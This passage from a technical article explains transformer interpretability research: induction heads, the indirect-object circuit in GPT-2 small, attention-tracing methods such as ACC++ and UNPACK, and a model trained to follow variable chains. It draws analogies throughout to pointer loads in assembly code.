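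$$s_{ij} = t_i^\top \,(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E)\, t_j .$$

The matrix in brackets is a table of attention scores, with a row for each possible token at the reading position and a column for each possible token at a source position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this QK table has about 2.5 billion entries. They are far from independent, because $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together contain only 98,304 numbers, and every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 patterns. A second table of the same size, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives the effect of reading each token on the score of each possible next token, where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into those scores.

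Elhage and his colleagues could infer a head's behaviour from the largest entries. For example, some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. Their models usually had a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" where no space came before it, as after an opening quotation mark.

The tables also explain some errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK table makes the head attend from either "in" or "at" back to "keep", and the OV table then promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case. A load in a program likewise returns the contents of a location regardless of which pointer led there.

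Entries in different rows are not comparable, because softmax normalizes the scores for each reading position separately. Adding 5 to every entry in a row would change no attention weight, so an entry shows a strong preference only if it is large relative to the rest of its row.

### Key composition

In a two-layer model, the vector at a source position also contains whatever the first-layer heads wrote there. Suppose one of them, head $p$, puts almost all its weight on the previous token. The vector at position $j$ is then approximately

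$$x_j \approx W_E t_j + W_{OV}^{p} W_E\, t_{j-1} + \text{contributions of other heads}.$$

Inserting this into the score of a second-layer head produces a separate term for each ingredient. The term that involves head $p$ is

$$t_i^\top\, C\, t_{j-1}, \qquad C = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{p} W_E .$$

$C$ is another vocabulary table, but it compares the current token with the token before the source position. If its diagonal entries are large, the head attends to positions right after an earlier copy of the current token. Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's key. Earlier heads can also change the query, which is how the circuit in the next section works.

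With 12 heads in the first layer, the query and the key each have 13 ingredients, so the full score has 169 terms. Most of them depend on where the first-layer heads attend, which changes with the text. The term with $C$ is simpler because the previous-token head reads one step back in every text. This fixed offset, like the one in `[esp+4]`, lets an analyst resolve the read without running the model.

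### The algorithm on A B C A

Elhage and his colleagues put a special start token at position 0 of every text, so in the sequence A B C A, the first B is at position 2. The previous-token head runs first and marks each position with the preceding token. By the time the induction head runs, position 2 contains both its own token, B, and the mark "after A".

The induction head compares the token at its reading position with these marks:

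1. At position 1, the token is A. The only mark is "after start", so nothing matches, and the head attends mostly to the start token.
2. At position 2, the token is B. The marks so far are "after start" and "after A", so the head again attends mostly to the start token.
3. At position 3, the token is C, and no mark says "after C".
4. At position 4, the token is A, which matches the mark "after A" at position 2. The head reads position 2, and its OV circuit raises the score of B as the next token.

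The table works through the fourth step with invented scores of 8 for a match, 4 for the start token and 0 for anything else.

| Source position | Token | Mark | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | none | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | A | after start | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | B | after A | 8 | 0.981 |
| 3 | C | after B | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | A | after C | 0 | 0.0003 |

At position 3, where nothing matches, the same scores give the start token a weight of 0.95. Elhage and his colleagues call this a resting position. The start token's value vector is small, so the head adds little to the residual stream. The start token serves the same purpose as the "null" key Bates added to his hand-built transformer.

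In the record analogy, the key uses one field of position 2 (the mark) and the value uses another (the token). The read is therefore like searching a list of records for the one labelled A, whereas `mov eax, [edi]` needs no search.

Elhage and his colleagues note that if a model adds a position signal to the residual stream, the signal works somewhat like a token's address, and heads can do a kind of pointer arithmetic with it. One head could copy the position signal of the earlier A, and a later head could attend to the token right after that position. Heads in their own models could not copy position signals, because those models added the signals only when computing queries and keys.

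### What the weights leave open

According to the weights, the token before the source position must match the current token. Value-set analysis can't express this condition because it describes an address as a region and a set of offsets. An analyst can find the positions that satisfy the condition only by searching the text for earlier copies of the current token.

The search may also find several matches. In the sequence A B C A D A, positions 2 and 5 both follow an A. At the last A, each gets a score of 8 and a weight of about 0.495, so the head promotes B and D equally.

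Even when there is only one match, its weight depends on the rest of the text. If unrelated tokens extended the example to the models' full length of 2,048 tokens, the match would still score 8, but its weight would fall from 0.98 to about 0.59, because each of the roughly two thousand tokens that score 0 adds 1 to the softmax denominator. A load from memory returns the same number no matter how much else is stored there. The rule also does not give a sound points-to set, because the other terms of the score can put weight on positions that don't follow a match.

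Tracing the prediction of B requires both kinds of dependence. The value dependence leads to the B at position 2. The address dependence leads to the A at position 4, which supplied the query, and the A at position 1, which supplied the mark. A map of the induction head's attention shows only the link from position 4 to position 2, so it misses the address dependence. Cifuentes and Fraboulet's slice of the array program missed the value dependence instead.

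Gradient-based attribution, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, can also miss the A at position 1. When an attention weight is 0.98, a small change in its score changes the weight by only about 0.02 times as much. The method therefore attributes little of the output to the key, and Elhage and his colleagues warn that this hides the token that produced the match.

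### Checking the rule in a trained model

Elhage and his colleagues tested their account on a trained two-layer model. They first measured how strongly each second-layer head takes input from each first-layer head, and found that the second-layer heads with substantial key composition all drew on the same previous-token head. They then used the eigenvalues of $C$, the factors by which it stretches certain vectors, to check whether it matches tokens with themselves. A positive eigenvalue corresponds roughly to a group of tokens that match one another. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive in both the matching table and the copying table.

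This test is not circular, even though the heads were chosen for their strong key composition, because strong composition doesn't have to be positive. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* acknowledges that the measure is imperfect, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' scores for themselves.

The induction heads also attended to the right places when the input was a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where normal word statistics can't help.

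They later found a bug in the software behind their composition diagram. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two heads therefore match on more than the one preceding token.

### Rotary positions, normalisation and MLPs

Most current language models differ from these small ones in ways that break the simple table. Many use rotary position encoding, which treats the numbers in queries and keys as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its position. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions:

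$$s_{ij} = \sum_{t} |q_t|\,|k_t| \cos\big(\varphi_t + (i-j)\,\theta_t\big),$$

where $\varphi_t$ is the angle between query and key in pair $t$ before rotation, and $\theta_t$ is the rotation per position. With $\theta = 90°$ and $\varphi = -90°$, for example, a pair contributes most for the previous token, and just as much five, nine or thirteen tokens back. Pairs that rotate at other speeds have to break these ties. The plain matrix $W_{QK}$ now gives only the score of a position with itself, and a full description needs one vocabulary table for each distance.

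Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, showed that trained models rely on these rotations for the fixed offset. In three models with rotary encoding, he removed the part of the score that distinguishes looking forward from looking back, one head at a time. He measured the loss, or prediction error, on repeated sequences, where the computed read depends on the offset. In each model, the loss rose most when he altered one of the two heads that attended most strongly to the previous token. It rose from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B.

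Small two-layer models can learn induction without this mechanism, so the damage does not show that a model needs it for learning. When Li trained such models with the directional part suppressed throughout, they learned the task about 1.4 times more slowly and formed previous-token heads by another route.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before each layer reads it, makes the entries depend on the text. Elhage and his colleagues show that every step except the division by the vector's spread can be folded into the neighbouring matrices, but that division varies with the vector's contents. If it halved the query at position 4 in the example, the scores would become 4, 2 and 0, and the weight on B would drop from 0.98 to 0.84. The first layer doesn't have this problem, because each embedding can be normalised in advance.

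MLP layers are the greatest obstacle. They apply a non-linear function to the residual stream, so a later head's score no longer splits into a sum of tables over tokens. Elhage and his colleagues note that MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They expected their method to work on the circuits in such models that consist only of attention heads, but not on most of the network.

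### How the circuit forms in training

Olsson and colleagues looked for the same heads in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They argued that induction heads carry out most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is late in a sequence than early in it. Models of every size with more than one layer acquired most of it in a short period early in training, which is visible as a bump in the training loss. The researchers proposed that in large models the match can be approximate, so a head may continue a pattern after a token that only resembles the earlier one.

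*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, places this period at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in Olsson's models. It also notes that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the finished model uses it. Olsson and her colleagues therefore changed when the heads formed by building the previous-token step into the attention calculation, which let the induction circuit form in a single layer. The timing of in-context learning shifted too.

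*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later, more direct test, in which researchers silenced every induction head while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so other heads or layers must have contributed. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

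The evidence that induction heads depend on previous-token heads is less secure in 1-billion-parameter models. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removed the eight strongest previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, and accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from 4.05% to zero. However, the starting accuracy was low and the controls were erratic. In a related test on the same model, accuracy after removing nine different random selections of heads ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%. Li's comparison of weights supports the dependence more firmly. For all six induction heads he examined, three in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-410m, the matching weights overlapped more with the output of the main previous-token head than with that of any other earlier head.

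The order of events in training fits this dependence. Li tracked two Pythia models through 22 checkpoints each. Attention to the previous token jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction followed within the same period.

The change looks sudden, but its causes may build up gradually. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads to the training examples that most influenced them. It reports that these examples were spread evenly over training and that the mechanism kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the critical period. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a minimal version of the task in a modified transformer. Only three dimensions of the weights accounted for the head's emergence, and the time until it emerged grew with the square of the context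 length.

Xu also examined what a head does before it starts to retrieve information. He trained a 51-million-parameter model on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model later had to repeat. Across 2,000 test prompts, the output of four first-layer heads spanned about 2 directions at step 400 and about 22 by step 800. He interprets this as a switch from reading one default position, probably the first or most recent token, to reading wherever the code appears. At step 4,000, the four heads gave the code 14% to 27% of their attention. Removing them cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

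The default position is inferred from the heads' outputs, since Xu reports their attention only for the later checkpoint. He calls the heads "induction-style", but they can't be running the two-layer algorithm because there is no earlier head to mark the positions. The codes came from a fixed list of 512 words, so a first-layer vocabulary table would be enough to identify them.

An induction head in Pythia 1B went through a similar change in two stages. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu reports that the head's output spanned about 2 directions at first and 27 after 0.5 billion training tokens. At that point, the head still gave the correct induction target less attention than it gave an average position. By 6.3 billion tokens, it gave the target 172 times the average. The output therefore varied with the text well before the head followed the matching rule, so a varying output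 alone does not show which rule a head uses.

The rule can also move between heads during training. In Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads found at either point were induction heads at both. Two of the strongest early heads in OLMoE had almost completely lost the pattern by the end. A matching table read from one checkpoint may therefore describe a head that no longer performs induction in the finished model, even though the model still can.

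## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2: earlier heads that change where a later head reads

In the induction circuit, an earlier head changes the keys. An earlier head can also change a later head's query, which can make the later head read from a different position even though its weights and the available positions stay the same. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found such a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that OpenAI released in 2019.

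The test sentences stop just before a name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is Mary, the indirect object, which can be found by listing the names and discarding the one that occurs twice. On 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one.

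### The heads and what they read

The example has 14 tokens. Mary is at position 2, John is at positions 4 and 10, and the model makes its prediction at position 14, the final "to". Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction with path patching, an interchange intervention that replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, such as the route into another head's query. The replacement output came from running the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names. If patching a route reduced the model's preference for the correct name, that route mattered to the prediction.

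They identified 26 heads in seven classes. Five of the classes find and copy the answer:

| Heads | Reading position | Main source position | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 5 ("went") | 4 (first John) | mark "went" as following John |
| Duplicate-token | 10 (second John) | 4 (first John) | record that John is a repeat, and where he first occurred |
| Induction | 10 (second John) | 5 ("went") | record the same information by another route |
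| S-inhibition | 14 (final "to") | 10 (second John) | bring this information to the final position |
| Name-mover | 14 (final "to") | 2 (Mary) | copy the name into the prediction |

The induction heads find "went" by key composition, as in the two-layer models. Here, the later heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first John rather than to predict "went". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode that location.

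The four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) put an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second John, and the three name-mover heads put 0.59 on the indirect object. To check that name movers copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of 1,000 name tokens through each head's OV circuit and converted the result into token predictions. The original name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

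The other two classes are negative name movers, which also read names but lower their scores, and eight backup name movers, which mostly matter when the regular ones are missing. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular name movers, the score gap fell by only 5%.

### Query composition

The S-inhibition heads affect the answer by query composition, in which an earlier head's output becomes part of a later head's query. Let $h$ be what these four heads add to the residual stream at position 14, and let $r$ be the rest of the vector there. A name mover's score for source position $j$ is then

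$$s_{14,j} = (r + h)^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = r^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + h^\top W_{QK}\, x_j .$$

The term with $h$ raises or lowers the score of each source position. The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, the rest of the query matches every name equally well, and the S-inhibition heads subtract 4 from the score of each occurrence of John.

| Source position | Score from $r$ | Score from $h$ | Weight from $r$ alone | Weight from $r + h$ |
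|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Mary) | 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 4 (first John) | 5 | −4 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 10 (second John) | 5 | −4 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| each of the other 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The score for "Mary" does not change, but its attention weight rises because softmax redistributes the weight lost by the two occurrences of "John". In GPT-2, when Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries, attention shifted from the indirect object to the first mention of the subject.

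They then separated that contribution into two signals. A token signal lowers attention to any occurrence of the name John, and a position signal lowers attention to the place where John first occurred, whatever name is there. Together the signals accounted for the whole average difference in attention between the two names, and the position signal had the larger effect. The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching these heads' outputs so that only the position changed did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name did less than 8%.

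### Before or after "and"

"Position" could mean a place in the sentence, the distance between the two Johns, or something else. Wang and colleagues did not determine which, but Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to interpret each direction as a feature.

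Three features in the output of layer 5, which contains one of the induction heads, had a clear effect on the answer. All three were active on repeated names. Two indicated that the name had appeared earlier before "and", and the third indicated that it had appeared after "and", as the repeated name John does in "Mary and John".

Kissane and colleagues tested this interpretation without the autoencoders. They patched in activations from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the subject, but kept the subject on the same side of "and". The model retained about 93% of its score gap, relative to a baseline in which those layers' outputs were removed. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it retained about 43%. The signal therefore identifies a location by its grammatical surroundings. It differs from an offset from a register because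 moving the names along the sentence hardly affects it.

They also found that the signal's effect depends on the order of the names. If the repeated name came after "and", as in the example, the signal lowers its score. If it came before "and", the signal raises the score of the name after "and", so the S-inhibition heads point partly to the right name instead of only away from the wrong one.

### Value dependence and address dependence

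The circuit makes it possible to define the two kinds of dependence exactly. Suppose an edit to the text changes a head's attention weights from $\alpha_j$ to $\alpha'_j$ and its values from $v_j$ to $v'_j$. The change in what the head reads is

$$\sum_j \alpha'_j v'_j - \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\, v'_j .$$

The sum with changed values, called the value dependence, measures the effect of new contents at the positions the head already read. The sum with changed weights, called the address dependence, measures the effect of reading from different positions.

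If Alice replaces Mary at position 2, the name movers should still read position 2 and copy "Alice". This is a value dependence through the OV circuit. If Mary replaces John at position 10, the right answer becomes John. The vectors at positions 2 and 4 stay the same, because in a left-to-right transformer they depend only on the tokens up to those positions. The name movers can therefore switch names only by changing their attention weights. This makes the answer's dependence on position 10 an address dependence through the QK circuit, and the name movers copy almost nothing from that position.

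The last two loads of the array program have the same structure:

| | Array program | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Read that sets the target | `mov edi, [esp+0]` | S-inhibition heads read position 10 |
| Where the result goes | register `edi` | residual stream at position 14 |
| Read that fetches the answer | `mov eax, [edi]` | name movers read position 2 |
| Value dependence of that read | the memory cell at the address in `edi` | Mary |
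| Address dependence of that read | `edi`, and the cell that supplied it | the second John, by way of the S-inhibition heads |

In both cases, the value that one read fetches serves as an address in the next, so an analyst has to label each dependence separately for each read. The S-inhibition heads copy information from the second John through their own OV circuits, but this information affects the answer only by changing where the name movers read.

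Wang and colleagues say the heads communicate by pointers, because they pass on a name's location instead of the name itself. In the example sentence, however, the signal mostly gives a location to avoid, unlike the address in `edi`, which is the location to read. Avoiding John is enough to select Mary because she is the only other name. In a sentence with a third name, the same signal would leave two candidates.

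### What a trace of values misses

A trace that follows only values leads from the prediction back through the name movers, which read position 2, to the Mary token. It correctly identifies the token that supplied the answer, but it omits positions 4, 5 and 10 and every head that works there. The same trace would fit a model that always copies the first name in the sentence, and such a model would be wrong whenever the subject came first.

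The trace also does not reveal a failure that follows from the circuit. GPT-2 small rejects the name that occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the share was 0.4%, so extra text alone does not explain the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

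Their account is also incomplete. When every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output, the model kept 87% of its score gap. But a search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently found a discrepancy of 3.09, almost as large as the original score gap of 3.56. The study also left MLP layers aside. Disabling any one of them after the first did little harm, but disabling all of those later layers together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

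### Finding the signal in the QK matrix

Path patching shows that a head influences another head's query, but it needs many runs and a suitable set of altered sentences, and it does not isolate the part of the vector that carries the influence. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for that part in the weights of the head that does the reading. The singular value decomposition splits the QK matrix into 64 pieces, one for each dimension of GPT-2's queries and keys:

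$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

Each piece pairs a direction $u_k$ at the reading position with a direction $v_k$ at the source position, and $\sigma_k$ sets its strength. It adds a lot to the score only if the vector at each position has a large component in the corresponding direction. GPT-2 also adds constant offsets to its queries and keys, which Franco and Crovella account for by appending a 1 to every vector.

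For each read, they treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise, and the rest as the signal. If the terms were 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four would sum to zero and count as noise, leaving 9 and 6 to make up the whole score of 15. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually had 20 or fewer terms, and often only 2 or 3. S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) consistently used about six. A previous-token head mostly used one. A duplicate-token head used many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

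The 64 pairs of directions come from the weights, so an analyst can compute them without any text. Which pairs matter depends on the text, so Franco and Crovella ran the model once on each sentence. Starting from the name movers, they measured how much each earlier head had written into the signal directions, kept the largest contributors, and repeated the procedure on those. For name mover 9.9, this identified S-inhibition heads 8.6, 7.3 and 7.9. When they used the full vectors instead, many heads appeared to contribute and the known connections did not stand out.

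To test the connections, they subtracted the signal from the residual stream or added a second copy. Removing it made the model worse at the task for almost every connection tested, and strengthening it made the model better. The edits were small, with a cosine similarity generally above 0.999 between the vectors before and after. After keeping only the most frequent connections over 256 sentences, 52% of the heads in the trace were in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and the trace contained 69% of that circuit's heads. The disagreement may not all be error, because the trace shows early heads adding features to the Mary token that the name movers later match, a contribution to the keys that Wang and colleagues had not pursued.

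### From scores to attention weights

The decomposition explains a score, but a head's choice depends on how that score compares with the others. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, added this comparison in a method usually shortened to ACC. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a short presentation of the same work, state the aim as finding the fewest earlier components and the smallest set of directions without which the read would not have happened. In place of softmax they use a linear quantity, relative attention, which is the score of the chosen position minus the average score of the others:

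$$c_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} s_{im}.$$

A position's relative attention is positive if it gets more than an equal share of the weight. Relative attention is linear, so it splits exactly into contributions from each earlier component and each pair of directions. The resulting subspaces were consistently small, and intervening on them affected the model's performance. The method also revealed signals that make a head attend to its resting position.

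With the invented scores above, averaging understates the effect of the S-inhibition heads. Mary's relative attention is 5 − 10/13, or about 4.2, without the heads and 5 − 2/13, or about 4.8, with them. The heads raise Mary's attention weight from 0.33 to 0.90 but supply only about an eighth of her relative attention, because the average counts the 11 irrelevant positions as heavily as the two Johns.

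*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called ACC++, which uses the actual softmax weight instead of the linear substitute. Each candidate signal is now what one earlier component writes in one singular direction. The method ranks candidates with integrated gradients, which adds up a signal's effect over a range of strengths and so is less affected by the near-zero gradients of a weight close to 1. It then removes the top candidates one at a time until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For rotary position encoding, it rotates the vectors before they enter the calculation, so each head needs only one QK matrix for all distances.

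The new circuits for the indirect object task are much smaller. A language model briefly described each signal based on texts in which the signal was strong. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fit those texts better than random texts.

| Model | Components per circuit, ACC | Components per circuit, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 63% |
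| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 31% |

The test for interpretability is weak because it only rules out descriptions that do no better than chance. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. They also chose the threshold by a rule of thumb. The trace stops at MLP layers and does not identify what caused them to write a signal.

Because ACC++ traces each sentence separately, it can show that one head receives different signals in different sentences, a difference that a list of the circuit's heads would barely show. GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. Name mover 9.9 was in both, but the signals reaching its query pointed in roughly opposing directions. When the indirect object came after the subject, four heads marked it with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6 wrote the same feature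 at the final position. This is close to what Kissane and colleagues found with "and". When the indirect object came first, as Mary does, the signals were more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

### Credit through queries and keys

The same omission affects methods that assign credit for a prediction to the input tokens. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) discusses two that need little compute. Direct logit attribution measures what each component directly adds to the answer's score, so it misses heads that act through later heads, as the S-inhibition heads do. Information flow routes trace influence back through the layers, but only along the value pathway, and they ignore sign, so a head that suppresses a name looks the same as one that promotes it.

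Their own method, UNPACK, starts with the answer's score and divides the credit among the components that contributed to it. At each attention head it passes the credit back in equal thirds through the values, keys and query, and it repeats this until all credit reaches the input tokens. It also treats each MLP layer as a lookup, with neurons as the entries, so it can continue through the layers where ACC++ stops. It needs one run of the model and no patching.

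On 100 sentences with GPT-2 small, the best version ranked the indirect object as the most important token 97% of the time. The best keys-only version did so 21% of the time, or 58% when the first token, which attracts much idle attention, was excluded. Chen and colleagues did not test a values-only version, so these figures measure the effect of dropping queries and values together, not how much a value-only trace loses.

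A second experiment tested for the suppression of John by measuring which tokens supported John over Mary as the answer. In control sentences without a repeated name, the last name got about 24% of the positive credit for its own prediction. In the original task, the second John got only about 7%, while the first John kept about 22%. Both are the same word, but the second also triggers the heads that steer the name movers away from that name. The gap between the two Johns was 12 to 15 points with all three pathways and 3 to 7 with keys alone.

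UNPACK also recovered the three connections that Wang and colleagues had described: S-inhibition heads into the queries of name movers, duplicate-token and induction heads into the values of S-inhibition heads, and previous-token heads into the keys of induction heads. The expected heads appeared in at least 95% of traces, typically among the top three. But Chen and colleagues looked for each connection in the pathway where they already expected it. Without that filter, MLP layers and early heads accumulate large totals because many paths run through them, and Chen and colleagues know of no ranking that picks out the important connections in an unfamiliar circuit.

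## A transformer trained to follow chains of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to report the value of a variable at the end of a short program. The program's text determines which lines the answer depends on, so an analyst can compare the model's reads with a known chain. English sentences don't specify where an attention head should read, so Wang and colleagues had to infer this from the behaviour of GPT-2 small.

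### The programs

Each program has 17 lines. Sixteen of them assign a digit or another variable to a one-letter variable, and the last asks for the value of one variable. A shortened example:

```
1  a = 3
2  c = a
3  b = 8
4  q = b
5  d = b
6  z = q
7  #z:
```

The answer is 8, reached by a chain of three steps: `z` gets its value from `q`, `q` gets its value from `b`, and `b` is 8. The other lines are distractors. Lines 1 and 2 form a separate chain, and line 5 branches off the right one. The dataset has equal numbers of chains with one, two, three and four steps. When the generator put a variable on the right-hand side, it chose which chain to extend with probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a three-step chain was 27 times as likely to grow as a one-step chain. Programs therefore tend to contain several long chains, and a model can't succeed by reporting the number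 from the longest one.

These programs have no branches, loops or pointers, so the conditions that make aliasing undecidable don't arise. Value-set analysis would make a strong update at every line and give each variable exactly one value. In compiled code, every access would also be direct, since `q = b` is a load from the address of `b` and a store to the address of `q`. The variables contain numbers, not addresses, so the program only copies the 8 from place to place, although Wu and colleagues call the task dereferencing. A transformer has no fixed address for `b`, so at line 4 it has to match content to find the line that assigns `b`.

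The model has 12 layers of 8 heads and 37.8 million parameters, and was trained on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy on programs outside the training set exceeded 99.9%.

### Three phases of training

For the first 800 steps, accuracy stayed near 12%, about what random guessing among ten digits would give. The model had learned only that the answer is a digit.

Around step 1,200, accuracy jumped to 56%. The model now mostly reported the number on line 1, or the number on line 2 if that line had one. It was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. This crude rule works because line 1 always contains a number, since there is no earlier variable for it to refer to, and because long chains are more likely to start from numbers on early lines, which have more lines after them. Accuracy on programs with one-step chains improved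 more slowly because their answer can be on any line.

In the last phase, which began around step 34,000, accuracy rose from 56% to over 99%, for every chain length and answer position. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with five other random seeds and saw the same three phases. In another run, they withheld 10% of the variable-digit pairings, and the model handled them about as well as the rest.

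### Following the number through the layers

Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how the trained model gets its answers. They changed only the number at the root of a program's chain, for example from `b = 8` to `b = 5`. They then patched the residual stream from the altered program into the original one, at one position and just before one layer at a time. If the model answered 5, the vector at that position carried the number at that layer.

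A patch has no effect if the number has not yet reached the position, or if later positions have already copied it and nothing reads the position again. The layers where patches succeed therefore show when the number passes through. In programs whose answer came after line 2, it moved along the right-hand sides of the chain, from the 8 to the `b` on line 4, to the `q` on line 6, to the `z` in the query and finally to the colon, where the model makes its prediction. Patching individual heads showed which of them moved it. Applied to the example, the result is:

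| Reading position | Source position | Heads with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| `b` on line 4 | `8` on line 3 | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| `q` on line 6 | `b` on line 4 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| `z` on line 7 | `q` on line 6 | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| `:` on line 7 | `z` on line 7 | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in two steps of the chain, so the steps do not each use a separate set of heads. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents variables in a similar way at every step.

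A head at line 4 can find the 8 only if the vector at the 8 contains the name `b` as well as the digit. Wu and colleagues found the name and the digit in separate parts of the residual stream. Ten directions predicted the digit at a right-hand side, and 26 predicted the name of the variable on the left of the same line. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the intended effect in about 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in about 87%. Later heads match one field of the vector and copy another, as in the induction circuit.

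*Assign and Add* (2026) studies a smaller transformer that looks up two variables and adds them. It reports that heads in the first layer copy each variable's name to the constant assigned to it, and copy the names of the variables in the sum to the equals sign. The second layer then matches the names at the equals sign with those at the constants. The matrix that compares them has its large entries on the diagonal, like the matching table $C$ of an induction head.

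The altered program differs from the original only in a digit, so the root-number patches trace value dependences. They don't show which letters led each head to its source. Swapping name directions tests that, but only for the name field as a whole.

In four-step programs, patches stopped working after the second right-hand side of the chain, although the model still answered correctly. Several positions may carry copies of the number by then, so that changing one is not enough, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

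Wu and colleagues also looked for a complete table of variables, like the one value-set analysis keeps for each point in a program. They trained linear classifiers to read every variable's value from the vector at the end of each line. The best classifier got 31% of the assigned variables right and the whole table right only 9% of the time. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. However, the classifiers read the vectors at the newline tokens, while patching located the number at the right-hand sides, so the test could have missed a table spread over the right-hand-side tokens.

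### A right answer from the wrong read

If `b = 8` were on line 1 of the example, the chain from `z` to 8 would be the same and the model would still answer 8, but patching shows that the number would take a different route. In programs with two or more steps and the answer on line 1, layer 1 moves the number directly to the final colon, before any head can have followed the chain. The number from line 1 therefore acts as a default answer, which later heads override when the chain leads elsewhere. One-step programs with the answer on line 1 seem to use both routes.

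The model learned this shortcut in the second phase of training and kept it, while a similar shortcut for line 2 faded. When the answer was on line 1, patches at the colon just after layer 1 succeeded more than 80% of the time throughout training.

The program text therefore reliably shows the answer and the lines it depends on, but it does not reliably show the model's reads. Someone who predicted the reads from the chain would be wrong about most programs with the answer on line 1, and the model's accuracy would not reveal the error, because both routes return the same digit. The difference became visible when Wu and colleagues changed the length of the programs. The model stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

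### Why longer chains need more layers

A processor follows a chain of three pointers with three loads:

```
mov eax, [eax]
mov eax, [eax]
mov eax, [eax]
```

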